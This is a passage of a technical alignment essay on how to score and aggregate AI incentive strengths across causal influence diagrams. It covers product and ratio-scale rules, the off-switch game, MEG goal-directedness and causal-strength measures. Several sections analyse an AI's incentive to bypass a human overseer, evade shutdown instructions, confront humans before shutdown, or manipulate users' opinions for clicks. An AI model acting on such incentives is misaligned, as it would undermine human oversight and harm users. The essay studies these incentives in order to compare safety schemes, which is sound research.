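Comparing products is reliable only if a score of zero means no incentive. Adding 5 to every score under diagram 1 gives products of 72 for A, 63 for B and 66 for C, so A falls from first to last. Adding anything more than 2 is enough to change the winner, because B overtakes A. A test that reports some incentive when there is none could easily cause such an error. So could reporting each score as a difference from the current system's score, which was harmless for the sum. Dividing by the current system's score is safe for products if that score isn't zero, because it only changes the unit.

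### When a score is exactly zero

Suppose an edit to scheme C removes its incentive under diagram 3, so that its scores become (6, 3, 0). Its product is now 0, so it ranks first, even though it is still the worst of the three schemes under diagram 1. A scheme with scores of (600, 300, 0) would tie with it. This is the opposite of what happens in welfare economics, where a zero for one person puts the whole society at the bottom of the ranking.

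This tie violates strong Pareto, and no choice of weights can prevent it. If two diagrams have equal weight, the scores (1, e) and (2, e/2) have the same product, so they tie for every positive e. As e approaches zero, continuity requires (1, 0) and (2, 0) to tie, but strong Pareto ranks (1, 0) higher. Unequal positive weights lead to the same contradiction, with a different fraction of e in place of e/2.

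Zeros are likely to be common when schemes work by editing diagrams. Many schemes aim to cut every path through a variable to the reward, which removes the incentive entirely under the graphical test from Everitt and colleagues. The product rule therefore works worst when a scheme fully succeeds under one diagram and fails under another.

Replacing each zero with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of number can decide the ranking. If 0.1 replaces each zero, the edited scheme C has a product of 1.8 and a scheme with scores of (0, 0, 200) has a product of 2, so C is better. If 0.01 replaces each zero, the products are 0.18 and 0.02, so C is far worse.

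A team could give up continuity instead. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examine this option for any concept with several dimensions, such as how democratic a country is. They point out that strong Pareto then rules out treating dimensions symmetrically if they have no common unit. With two diagrams, for example, anonymity makes (0, 1) and (1, 0) tie. Doubling the scores under diagram 2 must preserve the tie, so (0, 2) ties with (1, 0) and therefore with (0, 1), which strong Pareto forbids. A team using a discontinuous rule would have to decide in advance which diagram's zeros matter more. Hedden and Nebel find such hierarchies unattractive, and it is hard to see what would justify one between two equally plausible diagrams.

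### Net scores that can be negative

A team might want one number that covers both good and bad incentives. For example, a recommender should respond to users' interests but shouldn't try to change their opinions. If it gains 4 by changing opinions and 6 by responding to interests, its net score is 4 − 6 = −2. Net scores have a true zero, but they can be positive or negative, so the dictatorship result applies to them.

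*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a shorter proof than the original. It is easiest to follow with two diagrams, with scores reversed here so that lower is better. Let N be a scheme with a net score of 0 under both. Changing units never affects N's scores, but it can turn (5, −1) into (0.01, −100) or any other pair with the same signs. Therefore, all schemes that are positive under diagram 1 and negative under diagram 2 must compare with N in the same way as each other, and the same holds within the group of schemes with the opposite signs.

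Suppose both kinds of scheme were worse than N. Then (−1, ½), which is one of these schemes, would be worse than N, and so would (0, 1), which is worse than (−1, ½) under both diagrams. By continuity, any scheme close enough to N is better than (0, 1), so some (d, 0) with positive d is better than (0, 1). By the same reasoning, (d, 0) is worse than N, so some (0, e) with positive e is better than (d, 0). But a change of unit under diagram 2 turns (0, 1) into (0, e) and leaves (d, 0) unchanged. Since (d, 0) is better than (0, 1), it must be better than (0, e), which contradicts the previous step. A mirror-image argument shows that the two kinds can't both be better than N.

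One kind is therefore better than N and the other worse, so the sign of a scheme's score under one diagram settles every comparison with N. Nebel extends this to comparisons between other schemes. Suppose diagram 1 is the decisive one and that (2, 0) and (1, 0) tie. Doubling the unit halves the scores, so (1, 0) must also tie with (½, 0), then with (¼, 0), and so on. In the limit it must tie with N, which contradicts the previous step. Continuity then rules out any influence from the other diagram, even in breaking ties.

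The simplest remedy is to avoid subtracting one score from the other. A team can rank schemes on unwanted incentives alone and weigh the wanted ones separately, or divide one score by the other if both are always positive.

Mixing kinds of scores causes a similar problem. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about groups of dimensions that have different types of scale, with no comparability between groups. If a rule is continuous and meets the other usual conditions, one group alone determines the overall ranking. Causal models could easily produce such a mix, since some may have well-estimated functions while others support only a ranking of schemes. Suppose diagram 2 supports only a ranking. Squaring its scores then changes nothing meaningful, but it raises A's product from 12 to 48 and leaves B's at 18, so A overtakes B. A weighted product can avoid this only by giving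 diagram 2 either no weight or all of it.

### What a common unit adds

If the diagrams share a unit as well as a true zero, the only permitted change is to multiply all the scores in the table by the same number. Differences, levels and ratios then all make sense across diagrams. Besides the sum and the worst-case rule, this allows a family of rules associated with the economist Anthony Atkinson, which Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, describe as relying on ratios. For unwanted incentives, a version of this family ranks schemes by the lowest value of

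s(x, 1)^r + s(x, 2)^r + … + s(x, n)^r,

where r is a positive number that the team chooses. Changing the common unit multiplies every total by the same amount, so the order doesn't change.

When r is 1, this is the ordinary sum. As r grows, the highest score matters more, and the ranking approaches the worst-case rule. As r approaches 0, the ranking of positive scores approaches that of the plain product. In the invented table, A comes first for every positive r, while B and C swap places when r is about 0.7. When r is 2, the totals are 26 for A, 86 for B and 49 for C.

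With an r above 1, the team can treat an increase as worse the higher the score already is, which an interval scale did not allow. When r is 2, raising a score from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the total, whereas raising it from 9 to 10 adds 19. Zeros are also harmless, because removing an incentive under one diagram no longer hides the incentives under the others. The edited scheme C scores 45 and still ranks behind A.

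Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, notes that even a shared ratio scale rules out some reasonable views that give priority to the worse off when utilities can be negative as well as positive. If scores are cubed, for example, going from 3 to 4 counts for more than going from 1 to 2, as a cautious team would want. But going from −4 to −3 also counts for more than going from −2 to −1, so below zero the rule gives the most weight to changes among the safest scores. A threshold such as "reject any scheme that scores above 8" is also still impossible, because the common unit is arbitrary.

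### Whether a rule may depend on its unit

That last restriction seems odd, since a speed limit of 50 depends on the unit but is still meaningful if the sign also says "km/h". Morreau and Weymark argue that the usual invariance conditions go wrong here because they treat two different changes alike. If every score doubles, the incentives may have become twice as strong, or somebody may have halved the unit. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a rule that is unaffected by the change of unit must also be unaffected by the change in incentives.

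Their example involves two people and a minimum acceptable level of welfare, set at 25. If everyone reaches the minimum under both options, the option with the higher total wins. Otherwise, the option that is better for its worst-off person wins. Option X gives the two people 40 and 70, and option Y gives them 50 each, so X wins on the total. Now suppose everyone's welfare really falls by half. X gives 20 and 35, Y gives 25 each, and Y wins because X leaves someone below the minimum. If we then halve the unit of measurement, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), but the minimum becomes 50 and Y should still win. The welfare numbers are the same as at the start but the right answer is different, which the standard independence condition doesn't allow.

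The proposed solution is to give the rule the scale as well as the scores. Independence then applies only when the scale stays the same, and invariance only when the scores and scale change together. This removes most of the theorems' force, because a team can pick one scale and choose any ordering on it that meets its other conditions, and invariance merely translates that ordering into other units. This works even if the scores are ordinal and non-comparable, the case in which Arrow's theorem applies.

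Hedden and Nebel give a different argument for the same objection. The theorems need both independence and invariance, but independence seems reasonable when a number always stands for the same real quantity, and invariance when a change of scale may have altered what the number stands for. Nebel's framework avoids this ambiguity by replacing the numbers with the quantities they represent, so that every change to an input is a real change.

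The objection matters for safety. Suppose all the incentives under diagram 3 really become a hundred times stronger. A team that learned of this would have good reason to reconsider its choice, but the product rule still ranks the schemes A, B, C, as if only the unit had changed. If the units are comparable, the sums become 305, 903 and 209, so C, which has the weakest incentive under diagram 3, moves into first place.

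But specifying the unit doesn't show that it was the right one to use. Two teams could each add the scores in the invented table and name their units, but if one measures diagram 2 in units a tenth of the size, they may rank different schemes first. Both satisfy the revised invariance condition, because each can translate its rule correctly into the other's units. They still disagree about how much an incentive under diagram 2 should count against one under diagram 1, and Morreau and Weymark's framework doesn't settle that. The sum is now meaningful even without a common unit, but it remains arbitrary unless somebody can justify the relative weight it gives the two diagrams.

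The approach is more useful for thresholds. Nebel describes a rule that assigns each person a special level of welfare, counts how many people are above their own level, and breaks ties using a fixed order of people. The rule doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. He likens this to picking out the boiling point of water and the mass of the standard kilogram, which we can do without having to compare heat with weight.

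For alignment schemes, a team could count the diagrams under which a scheme exceeds a safety limit and break ties by the product. If the limits are 3, 4 and 5, A exceeds none of them, while B and C each exceed one. The order is A, B, C, and it stays the same under any change of unit as long as the limits change too. The edited scheme C no longer wins, because its 6 under diagram 1 still exceeds the limit. However, a small change in a score can change the ranking abruptly if the score crosses a limit, and the rule counts every breach equally, however large.

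Nebel allows that a special level might be a brute fact about which outcomes are better. A safety team would need a further reason to treat a level as special, and a diagram might provide one. For example, it might show that a system gains by misleading its overseer only when the benefit exceeds the penalty for being caught. Nebel also grants that, other things being equal, a theory is preferable if it satisfies the general principle behind the invariance conditions. So a team whose ranking depends on a particular unit or limit still has to explain what is special about that unit or limit.

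## What numbers a causal influence diagram can supply

The theorems assume that a table of scores already exists. Filling one in for alignment schemes requires calculating incentive strength, and the method determines the scores' unit and whether they have a true zero. Most methods start from a structural causal influence model, because a diagram alone contains no numbers. Some compare two expected utilities, while others measure how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour or how much information passes along an arrow.

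### Three measures of one incentive

One measure comes from decision analysis. The value of control is the extra expected utility an agent could get if it chose how some variable X behaves, as well as making its usual decision:

max E[U, with X under the agent's control] − max E[U].

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say there is an intervention incentive when this difference is above zero. They quote a description of the difference as the most that a decision maker should pay a wizard to control the variable.

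We can call the second measure path cutting. It is the expected utility an agent loses if its decision can no longer influence X:

max E[U] − max E[U, with X beyond the decision's reach].

The third is the natural indirect effect, a term from the study of how causes work through intermediate steps. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a control incentive, an earlier name for the instrumental control incentive, exists when this effect is not zero. The effect is the gap between the two expected values in that incentive's definition, where d is the alternative decision:

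E[U] − E[U, with X as it would be under d].

An invented example shows how the three differ. A recommender chooses between a neutral post and a polarising one. The neutral post earns 0.50 clicks on average. The polarising post earns 0.05 fewer clicks directly, but it shifts the user's opinion with probability 0.6, and a shifted opinion adds 0.30 clicks.

| Situation | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.50 |
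| Polarising post | 0.50 − 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.63 |
| Polarising post, opinion stays as it was | 0.45 |
| Neutral post, opinion shifted at will | 0.80 |

The system does best by showing the polarising post, which earns it 0.63. If posts couldn't affect opinions, it would show the neutral one and earn 0.50, so path cutting gives 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13. Complete control over opinions would raise its earnings to 0.80, so the value of control is 0.80 − 0.63 = 0.17. The natural indirect effect is 0.63 − 0.45 = 0.18.

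Path cutting and the indirect effect differ by 0.05 because path cutting lets the system choose a different post. Once the polarising post can't shift opinions, the system switches to the neutral post and avoids the 0.05 loss. The indirect effect keeps the polarising post in place. The value of control measures how far the system's present influence falls short of complete control. With complete control, the system would avoid the 0.05 loss and shift the opinion every time instead of six times in ten, which adds another 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12.

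The three measures can also move in different directions. The next table changes only the probability that the polarising post shifts the user's opinion.

| Probability of a shift | Best post | Path cutting | Value of control | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Neutral | 0 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | Polarising | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | Polarising | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Suppose an alignment scheme makes users harder to sway and so lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.1. The scheme removes the incentive as measured by path cutting, but makes it nearly twice as strong as measured by the value of control, because the system now has less influence and a wizard could add more. Carey and colleagues make a related criticism using a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program cannot cause this. They conclude that the value of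 control overstates the incentives that shape an agent's decisions.

The indirect effect isn't zero in the first row, even though the system shows the neutral post. Shifting opinions would gain it 0.03 clicks, but showing the polarising post would lose it 0.05, so it leaves opinions alone. The formal definition still counts this as an instrumental control incentive, because it requires only that two expected values differ. Path cutting is more useful if incentive strength means how much an agent gains by influencing a variable it should leave alone.

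The indirect effect also requires a choice of the alternative decision d. If a third post shifts opinions with probability 0.2, the effect is 0.18 relative to the neutral post but 0.63 − (0.45 + 0.06) = 0.12 relative to the third post. Path cutting requires a similar choice of what the user's opinion would be if posts had no effect on it. A drug trial has a natural baseline, which is not taking the drug, but when a recommender has been running for years, it is much less clear which opinions count as the user's own.

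A causal influence diagram can also measure incentives to obtain information. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on a step counter. The system would gain nothing by forcing the counter to show a particular number, but it would benefit from making the counter more accurate. The value of control is therefore positive, while the value of setting the variable to a fixed outcome is zero. The value of observing a variable is the best expected utility with the information link minus the best without it. A team considering a scheme that removes a link can use this difference to see how much performance it would give up.

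### The zero is real but the unit is arbitrary

An agent that maximises expected utility behaves in the same way if every utility U becomes aU + b, where a is positive. This change therefore shows which features of a score are meaningful. Each of the measures above subtracts one expected utility from another. If these are V and W, the new difference is

(aV + b) − (aW + b) = a(V − W).

The constant b cancels, but the factor a remains. Suppose the recommender's designers give it 200 points per click and subtract 30 points from every total. The neutral post now gets 70 points and the polarising one 96. Path cutting gives 26, the value of control 34 and the indirect effect 36. All three are 200 times larger than before, and subtracting the 30 points doesn't affect them.

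These measures are therefore ratio scales in the agent's own unit of utility, which the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal. The product rule suits such scores when they are all above zero, but the first row of the table shows that path cutting can give a score of zero even when the diagram has a path through the unwanted variable.

### The incentive to accept being switched off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave an early numerical measure of a wanted incentive. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

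Δ = E[π(U_a) × U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

Here U_a is the action's utility to the human, π(U_a) is the probability that the human allows it, and being switched off has utility 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. In their calculations with a bell-shaped distribution of beliefs, Δ grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the action's expected utility moves away from zero.

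Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected utility of 1. A rational human would allow only the good action, so waiting has an expected utility of 2 and Δ is 1. Adding 3 to every outcome, including being switched off, leaves Δ at 1. But if 3 is added only to the action, it is worth 7 or 1, so the human always allows it and Δ is 0. Setting the utility of being switched off to 0 is therefore harmless as long as any constant added to the other utilities is added to it too.

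The model of human error contains another hidden unit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U_a/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. Since the formula divides utility by β, β has the same unit as utility. In the example, Δ falls to 0.49 when β is 2 and to −0.02 when β is 5. A team that doubled the utilities but left β at 2 would get a Δ of 1.69 instead of 0.99, because it would have accidentally made the modeled human more reliable.

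The negative value means that the robot would rather bypass a human who makes too many mistakes. It also means that Δ can have either sign, so the dictatorship theorem for signed scores applies if the diagrams have separate units. A higher Δ is not always better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful.

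*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the earlier assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always waits for permission, the best expected payoff is 1. If it runs the older code immediately and waits only with the newer code, the expected payoff is 1.75. A commitment to always wait therefore lowers the expected payoff by 0.75.

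If the user could also see the code's version, always waiting would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 and lose nothing. So one information link, from the code to the user's decision, determines whether the assistant has an incentive to bypass the user. But Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant may defer less when the human knows more.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) questions the kind of utility these calculations use. It notes that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser must evade a shutdown instruction whenever evasion has higher utility. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, so obeying the instruction could take priority over any gain from finishing a task. Incentives would then need at least two numbers, one for each level of priority, and the theorems about single real-valued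 scores would no longer apply directly.

### Percentages bring back the problem of the zero

Dividing one utility by another removes the unit, but the result still depends on where the utility function's zero is set. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses such a ratio for the gain an AI agent would get by confronting humans before they can shut it down. It treats the incentive as negligible if the gain is less than 5% of the value of not confronting them. In the recommender, the 0.13 gain from influencing opinions is 26% of the 0.50 clicks available without that influence. If the designers add 3 points to every outcome, the percentage falls to 0.13/3.50, or 3.7%, although the system's behaviour stays the same.

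A percentage threshold therefore requires both the utility function and the gain to have a true zero. *The Veto Variable* (2026), on human override as a loss to a goal-directed agent, explicitly assumes that the measure of welfare in the welfare goals it considers has a designated zero and a lower bound. That seems more defensible when utility counts something, such as people fed, than when it is a reward that engineers have adjusted to make training work.

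Dividing by a difference avoids the problem. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full use, so a model with a poor sense of measurement can score 1 while building a mediocre tower of blocks. A linear score with these endpoints would be

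(actual − random) / (achievable − random),

which doesn't depend on either a or b. However, it measures how fully the model pursues a task, not how much it gains by influencing a particular variable.

The same approach would work for incentives, but the scores would depend on the available options. If we divide the 0.13 by the difference between the best and the worst post, and there are only two posts, that difference is also 0.13 and the score is 1. Adding a blank post that nobody clicks on raises the difference to 0.63 and lowers the score to 0.21, even though the system would never choose the blank post and its incentive to influence opinions hasn't changed. Relative utilitarianism has the same weakness, but its scores depend on the list of schemes instead of the agent's options.

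### Schemes that change the objective

The ratio-scale theorems let each diagram have its own unit but assume that all schemes within a diagram share one. That is reasonable for a scheme that removes an information link or a causal path but leaves the agent maximising the same utility function. A fall from 0.13 to 0.05 is then a real reduction.

When a scheme changes the objective, the utility function changes too. Suppose scheme A rewards clicks and scheme B rewards minutes of viewing, and path cutting gives A a score of 0.13 clicks and B a score of 2 minutes. These scores can't be ranked because their units differ, and measuring viewing in hours would reduce B's score to 0.03 without affecting what the agent does. Comparison isn't much easier when both scores are in clicks. Rewarding predicted clicks and rewarding real clicks are different objectives, and doubling either reward would double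 its score without changing the optimal policy.

Within one diagram, the only comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of units is between zero and non-zero scores. Suppose schemes A and B both have positive scores under every diagram. If A's unit is large enough, all its scores are lower than B's, and weak Pareto ranks A first. If the unit is small enough, they are all higher, and weak Pareto ranks B first. But if the unit is arbitrary, changing it must not change the ranking. No aggregation rule can satisfy both this requirement and weak Pareto, even with a single diagram.

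A comparison of zero with non-zero can still be informative. *MONA* (2025) makes one between two ways of training an agent on a multi-step task. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for everything that follows from an action. MONA optimises each step separately and adds an overseer's approval of the action, leaving the overseer to look ahead. Using the graphical criterion from Everitt and colleagues, the paper proves that an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent can have one only over the current step's state and rewards. This conclusion doesn't require a common unit, but if two schemes both leave some incentive over later states, the method can't show which leaves less.

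A resource that both agents use might provide a common unit. Suppose the agent under scheme A would give up 0.01 clicks for a second of computing time, and the agent under scheme B would give up half a minute of viewing. Then A's incentive of 0.13 clicks is worth 13 seconds of computing time, and B's incentive of two minutes of viewing is worth 4. But this comparison assumes that computing time is equally valuable to both agents. If scheme B made computing time more useful, its incentive would look weaker even if the gain from influencing users stayed the same.

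### Goal-directedness without a unit

The measures so far describe what an optimal agent would gain. A trained system may not be optimal, so we can also ask what its behaviour reveals about its goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats agency as a matter of degree and says that researchers still need precise, measurable definitions of goals and beliefs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers one candidate, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

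To calculate MEG, choose a decision and a utility function U that the system might be maximising. For each level of expected utility that it could reach, find the policy that reaches this level while being otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent pursuit of U at different levels of competence, with no further assumptions. Then choose the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and see how much better it does than a uniformly random guess. In symbols,

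MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[Σ (log m(D | observations) − log(1/k))],

where π is the actual policy, m is one of the maximally random policies, k is the number of options for decision D, and the sum covers all the decisions. The logarithms are natural ones.

In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse sees it and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For a single choice, the maximally random policies give each option a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β now stands for competence. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. Its average log-probability is

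0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and has a MEG of 0.69.

Replacing U with aU + b leaves MEG unchanged, because the set of policies covers every value of β. If U doubles, halving β gives the same policy. MacDermott and colleagues contrast this with inserting U into a standard formula with a fixed β. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the average log-probability would then be −0.13 with U and −0.018 with 2U, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed merely because the unit had changed.

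The invariance holds even when a is negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying the score by −1 when a policy does worse than chance. Either way, MEG's unit comes from the logarithm and is the same for every utility function, scheme and diagram.

MEG doesn't measure the size of an incentive, so it isn't the comparable score that Sen's approach needs. Suppose the recommender always shows the polarising post. Its MEG with respect to the user's opinion is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two posts. If a shifted opinion added only 0.10 clicks, the path-cutting score would fall from 0.13 to 0.01, but MEG would stay at 0.69. MEG would be the same even if opinions had no effect on clicks and the system chose the post for its more appealing headline. MEG therefore counts a reliable side effect as though it were a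 goal, whereas the instrumental control incentive excludes side effects.

The two ideas are connected in one case. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables block every route from a decision to its target, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. If posts could affect clicks only by changing opinions, a system that pursued clicks would seem to pursue opinions at least as strongly. In the example, posts also affect clicks directly, so the theorem doesn't apply.

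### MEG in a small experiment

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

The first experiment made the policy progressively more random. With one action in ten chosen at random, MEG for the true reward was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 at five in ten and was close to zero from seven in ten onwards. The researchers also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. MEG measured this way fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. Both measures therefore distinguished purposeful from random behaviour.

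In the second experiment, the policies were always optimal but the goal became larger and so easier to reach.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall in the middle column by noting that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The right-hand column stays high because the agent heads for the nearest part of the goal region, as if only those squares mattered. However, the middle column's score rises again at four squares. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the true reward gives, which couldn't happen if the search had included the true reward and found the best answer. The algorithm guarantees only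 a lower bound, because the search can stop at a utility function that isn't the best one.

In the middle column, all four policies pursue their goals perfectly, yet one scores more than twice as high as another. This matters to a team comparing alignment schemes, because a scheme that gives an agent a broader goal may lower MEG by making the task easier, even if the agent pursues that goal just as well. The experiment is small, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that calculating MEG may be impractical for large systems. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough.

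### Scores depend on how somebody draws the variables

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and also on their level of detail. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the chosen variables omit the one the system really pursues. They therefore recommend treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

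The mouse shows how much the level of detail can matter. Suppose an analyst records which paw the mouse uses first and splits "left" into three actions, all of which have the same effect. There are now four options, so a random guess has a log-probability of log ¼ = −1.39. When the cheese is on the right, the best prediction is certain. When it is on the left, the three left actions are equally good, so each gets a probability of ⅓. The optimal mouse's MEG is

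½ × log ⅓ + ½ × log 1 + 1.39 = 0.84.

Splitting the action raises the optimal mouse's score from 0.69 to 0.84, although the mouse reaches the cheese as often as before. The less reliable mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The ratio between the two scores falls from 3.6 to 3.4, so the split does more than change the unit. Dividing by the maximum possible score doesn't solve the problem, because the maximum is now 1.39 and a mouse that never misses the cheese would seem to be only 60% goal-directed.

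Copying an option does not affect path cutting or the value of control, because the best expected utility stays the same. But both measures depend on how the analyst divides what lies between the decision and the reward into variables. Suppose that whenever the polarising post shifts the user's opinion, it also makes the user angry, and that either effect is enough to add the 0.30 clicks. If only one path is cut, the other effect still brings in the clicks and the system loses nothing. Cutting both gives a score of 0.13. An analyst who draws a single variable, "state of mind", would therefore report an incentive of 0.13, while one who scores opinion and anger separately would report two zeros. To avoid this, a team has to agree on what the agent should leave alone before calculating any scores, and use the same set of variables for every scheme and diagram.

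Changes in an agent's circumstances affect MEG too. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in the first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that behaviour can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, such as optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation to new environments, which are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. It proposes looking inside the model for representations of the goal instead. These representations may help show which variables belong in the diagram, but they don't by themselves show how much the agent would gain by influencing those variables.

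### Causal strength in bits

Another way to avoid utility units is to measure how strongly one variable affects another. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) does this by treating an arrow as a communication channel. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains that the method cuts the arrow and feeds the cut end a random input that has the same distribution as the original variable but is independent of that variable. The arrow's strength is the relative entropy between the original distribution of all the variables and the new one, a measure of how much the two differ. With logarithms to base 2, the strength is in bits, whatever the diagram describes.

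Janzing and colleagues start from a list of properties that a measure of strength should have. For example, removing an arrow with zero strength should not contradict the data. If X affects Y and nothing else is involved, the strength should equal their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They also point out that a set of arrows can have positive strength even if each arrow in it has none, as with the paths through opinion and anger.

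For the recommender, the measure depends on the system's current policy. If the recommender chooses between the two posts by tossing a coin, the arrow from posts to opinions has a strength of about 0.40 bits. If it always shows the polarising post, the independent input is always that post too, so the strength is zero. This is the lowest possible score, even though this recommender has the clearest reason to influence opinions.

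Janzing and colleagues discuss an alternative that would avoid this, channel capacity, which is the most information the arrow could carry under any choice of inputs (about 0.41 bits here). They prefer mutual information because it reflects the influence that actually occurs, and because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from data. For incentives, potential influence seems more relevant, since an agent pursuing a goal may do things it has rarely done before.

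Neither number depends on how a shifted opinion affects clicks, so both stay the same if the 0.30 becomes 0.003 or if shifted opinions reduce clicks. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing a causal measure with a question that it clearly answers. Here, bits measure how far posts determine opinions, not whether the system benefits from changing them.

The strength of an arrow doesn't measure how much a system gains by choosing carefully, as an example adapted from Janzing and colleagues shows. A system chooses between two headlines. Half of the readers click only on the first, and half only on the second. If the system can't see which headline each reader prefers, it gets an average of 0.5 clicks per reader whatever it does. If it can, it can get 1. Suppose it tosses a coin in the first case and always picks the right headline in the second. The arrow from headlines to clicks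 has a strength of one bit in both cases, but choosing carefully gains the system nothing in the first and half a click per reader in the second.

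## Arguments for and against a common unit across diagrams

Measures of what an agent gains, such as path cutting, are in units of the agent's utility. Adding them across diagrams requires a reason to think that a point under one diagram is worth the same as a point under another. Sometimes the reason is simply that people who disagree about causes still agree about what the agent is maximising.

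### A shared outcome

Suppose two analysts draw different arrows between posts, opinions and clicks, but both give the recommender one point per click. A gain of 0.13 clicks is then the same size in both diagrams, so the scores can be compared without conversion. Their team can calculate the expected incentive strength by weighting each diagram's score by its credence in that diagram, which is how probable the team thinks the diagram is. If two diagrams express the same hypothesis, they share that hypothesis's credence instead of getting a vote each.

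Rival hypotheses can be compared when they share an outcome, as a medical example shows. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) describe a clinic with two treatments, here called old and new. With one choice of numbers, physicians give the old treatment to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover, and the new treatment to everyone else, a quarter of whom recover. If the treatments alone explain these figures, the new one raises the recovery rate by 25 percentage points. But in Park and Lee's model, age affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery, and 40% of patients would recover if everyone got the old treatment, compared with only 20% if everyone got the new one.

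The two hypotheses rank the treatments in opposite orders, but both predict recovery rates, so we can compare the size of the difference between treatments under each. The new treatment is 25 percentage points better under the first hypothesis and 20 points worse under the second. From these differences, which rankings alone don't provide, we can calculate that the new treatment has the higher expected recovery rate if our credence in the first hypothesis is above 20/45, or about 44%.

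Two diagrams can count the same thing in different units. When a diagram has several reward nodes, Holtman defines its expected utility as a sum in which a discount factor can make later rewards count for less. One click a day for ten days adds up to 10 without discounting, but only 6.5 if each day counts for nine-tenths as much as the day before. A team therefore has to use the same discount factor and time period in every diagram. This is routine, but without it, an incentive whose rewards come late could look weak in one diagram merely because its author discounted more heavily.

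### What the agent knows

Expected incentive strength is harder to interpret than an expected recovery rate, because an incentive depends on what the agent believes. Suppose an agent can choose whether to influence a variable. It gains 4 by doing so under diagram 1 and loses 4 under diagram 2, and the team considers the two diagrams equally probable.

An agent that knows which diagram is correct will influence the variable under diagram 1 and leave it alone under diagram 2. Its incentive strengths are 4 and 0, which average 2. If the agent shares the team's uncertainty, it expects a gain of (4 − 4)/2 = 0 from influencing the variable, so it has no incentive to do so.

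Both numbers are correct, but they describe different agents. We can represent both agents by combining the two diagrams into one and adding a chance node for which hypothesis is true. The incentive is 2 on average with an information link from that node to the decision, and 0 without it, so the agent would gain 2 by finding out which diagram is correct. A system could therefore show no incentive in early tests and acquire one as it learns about its environment.

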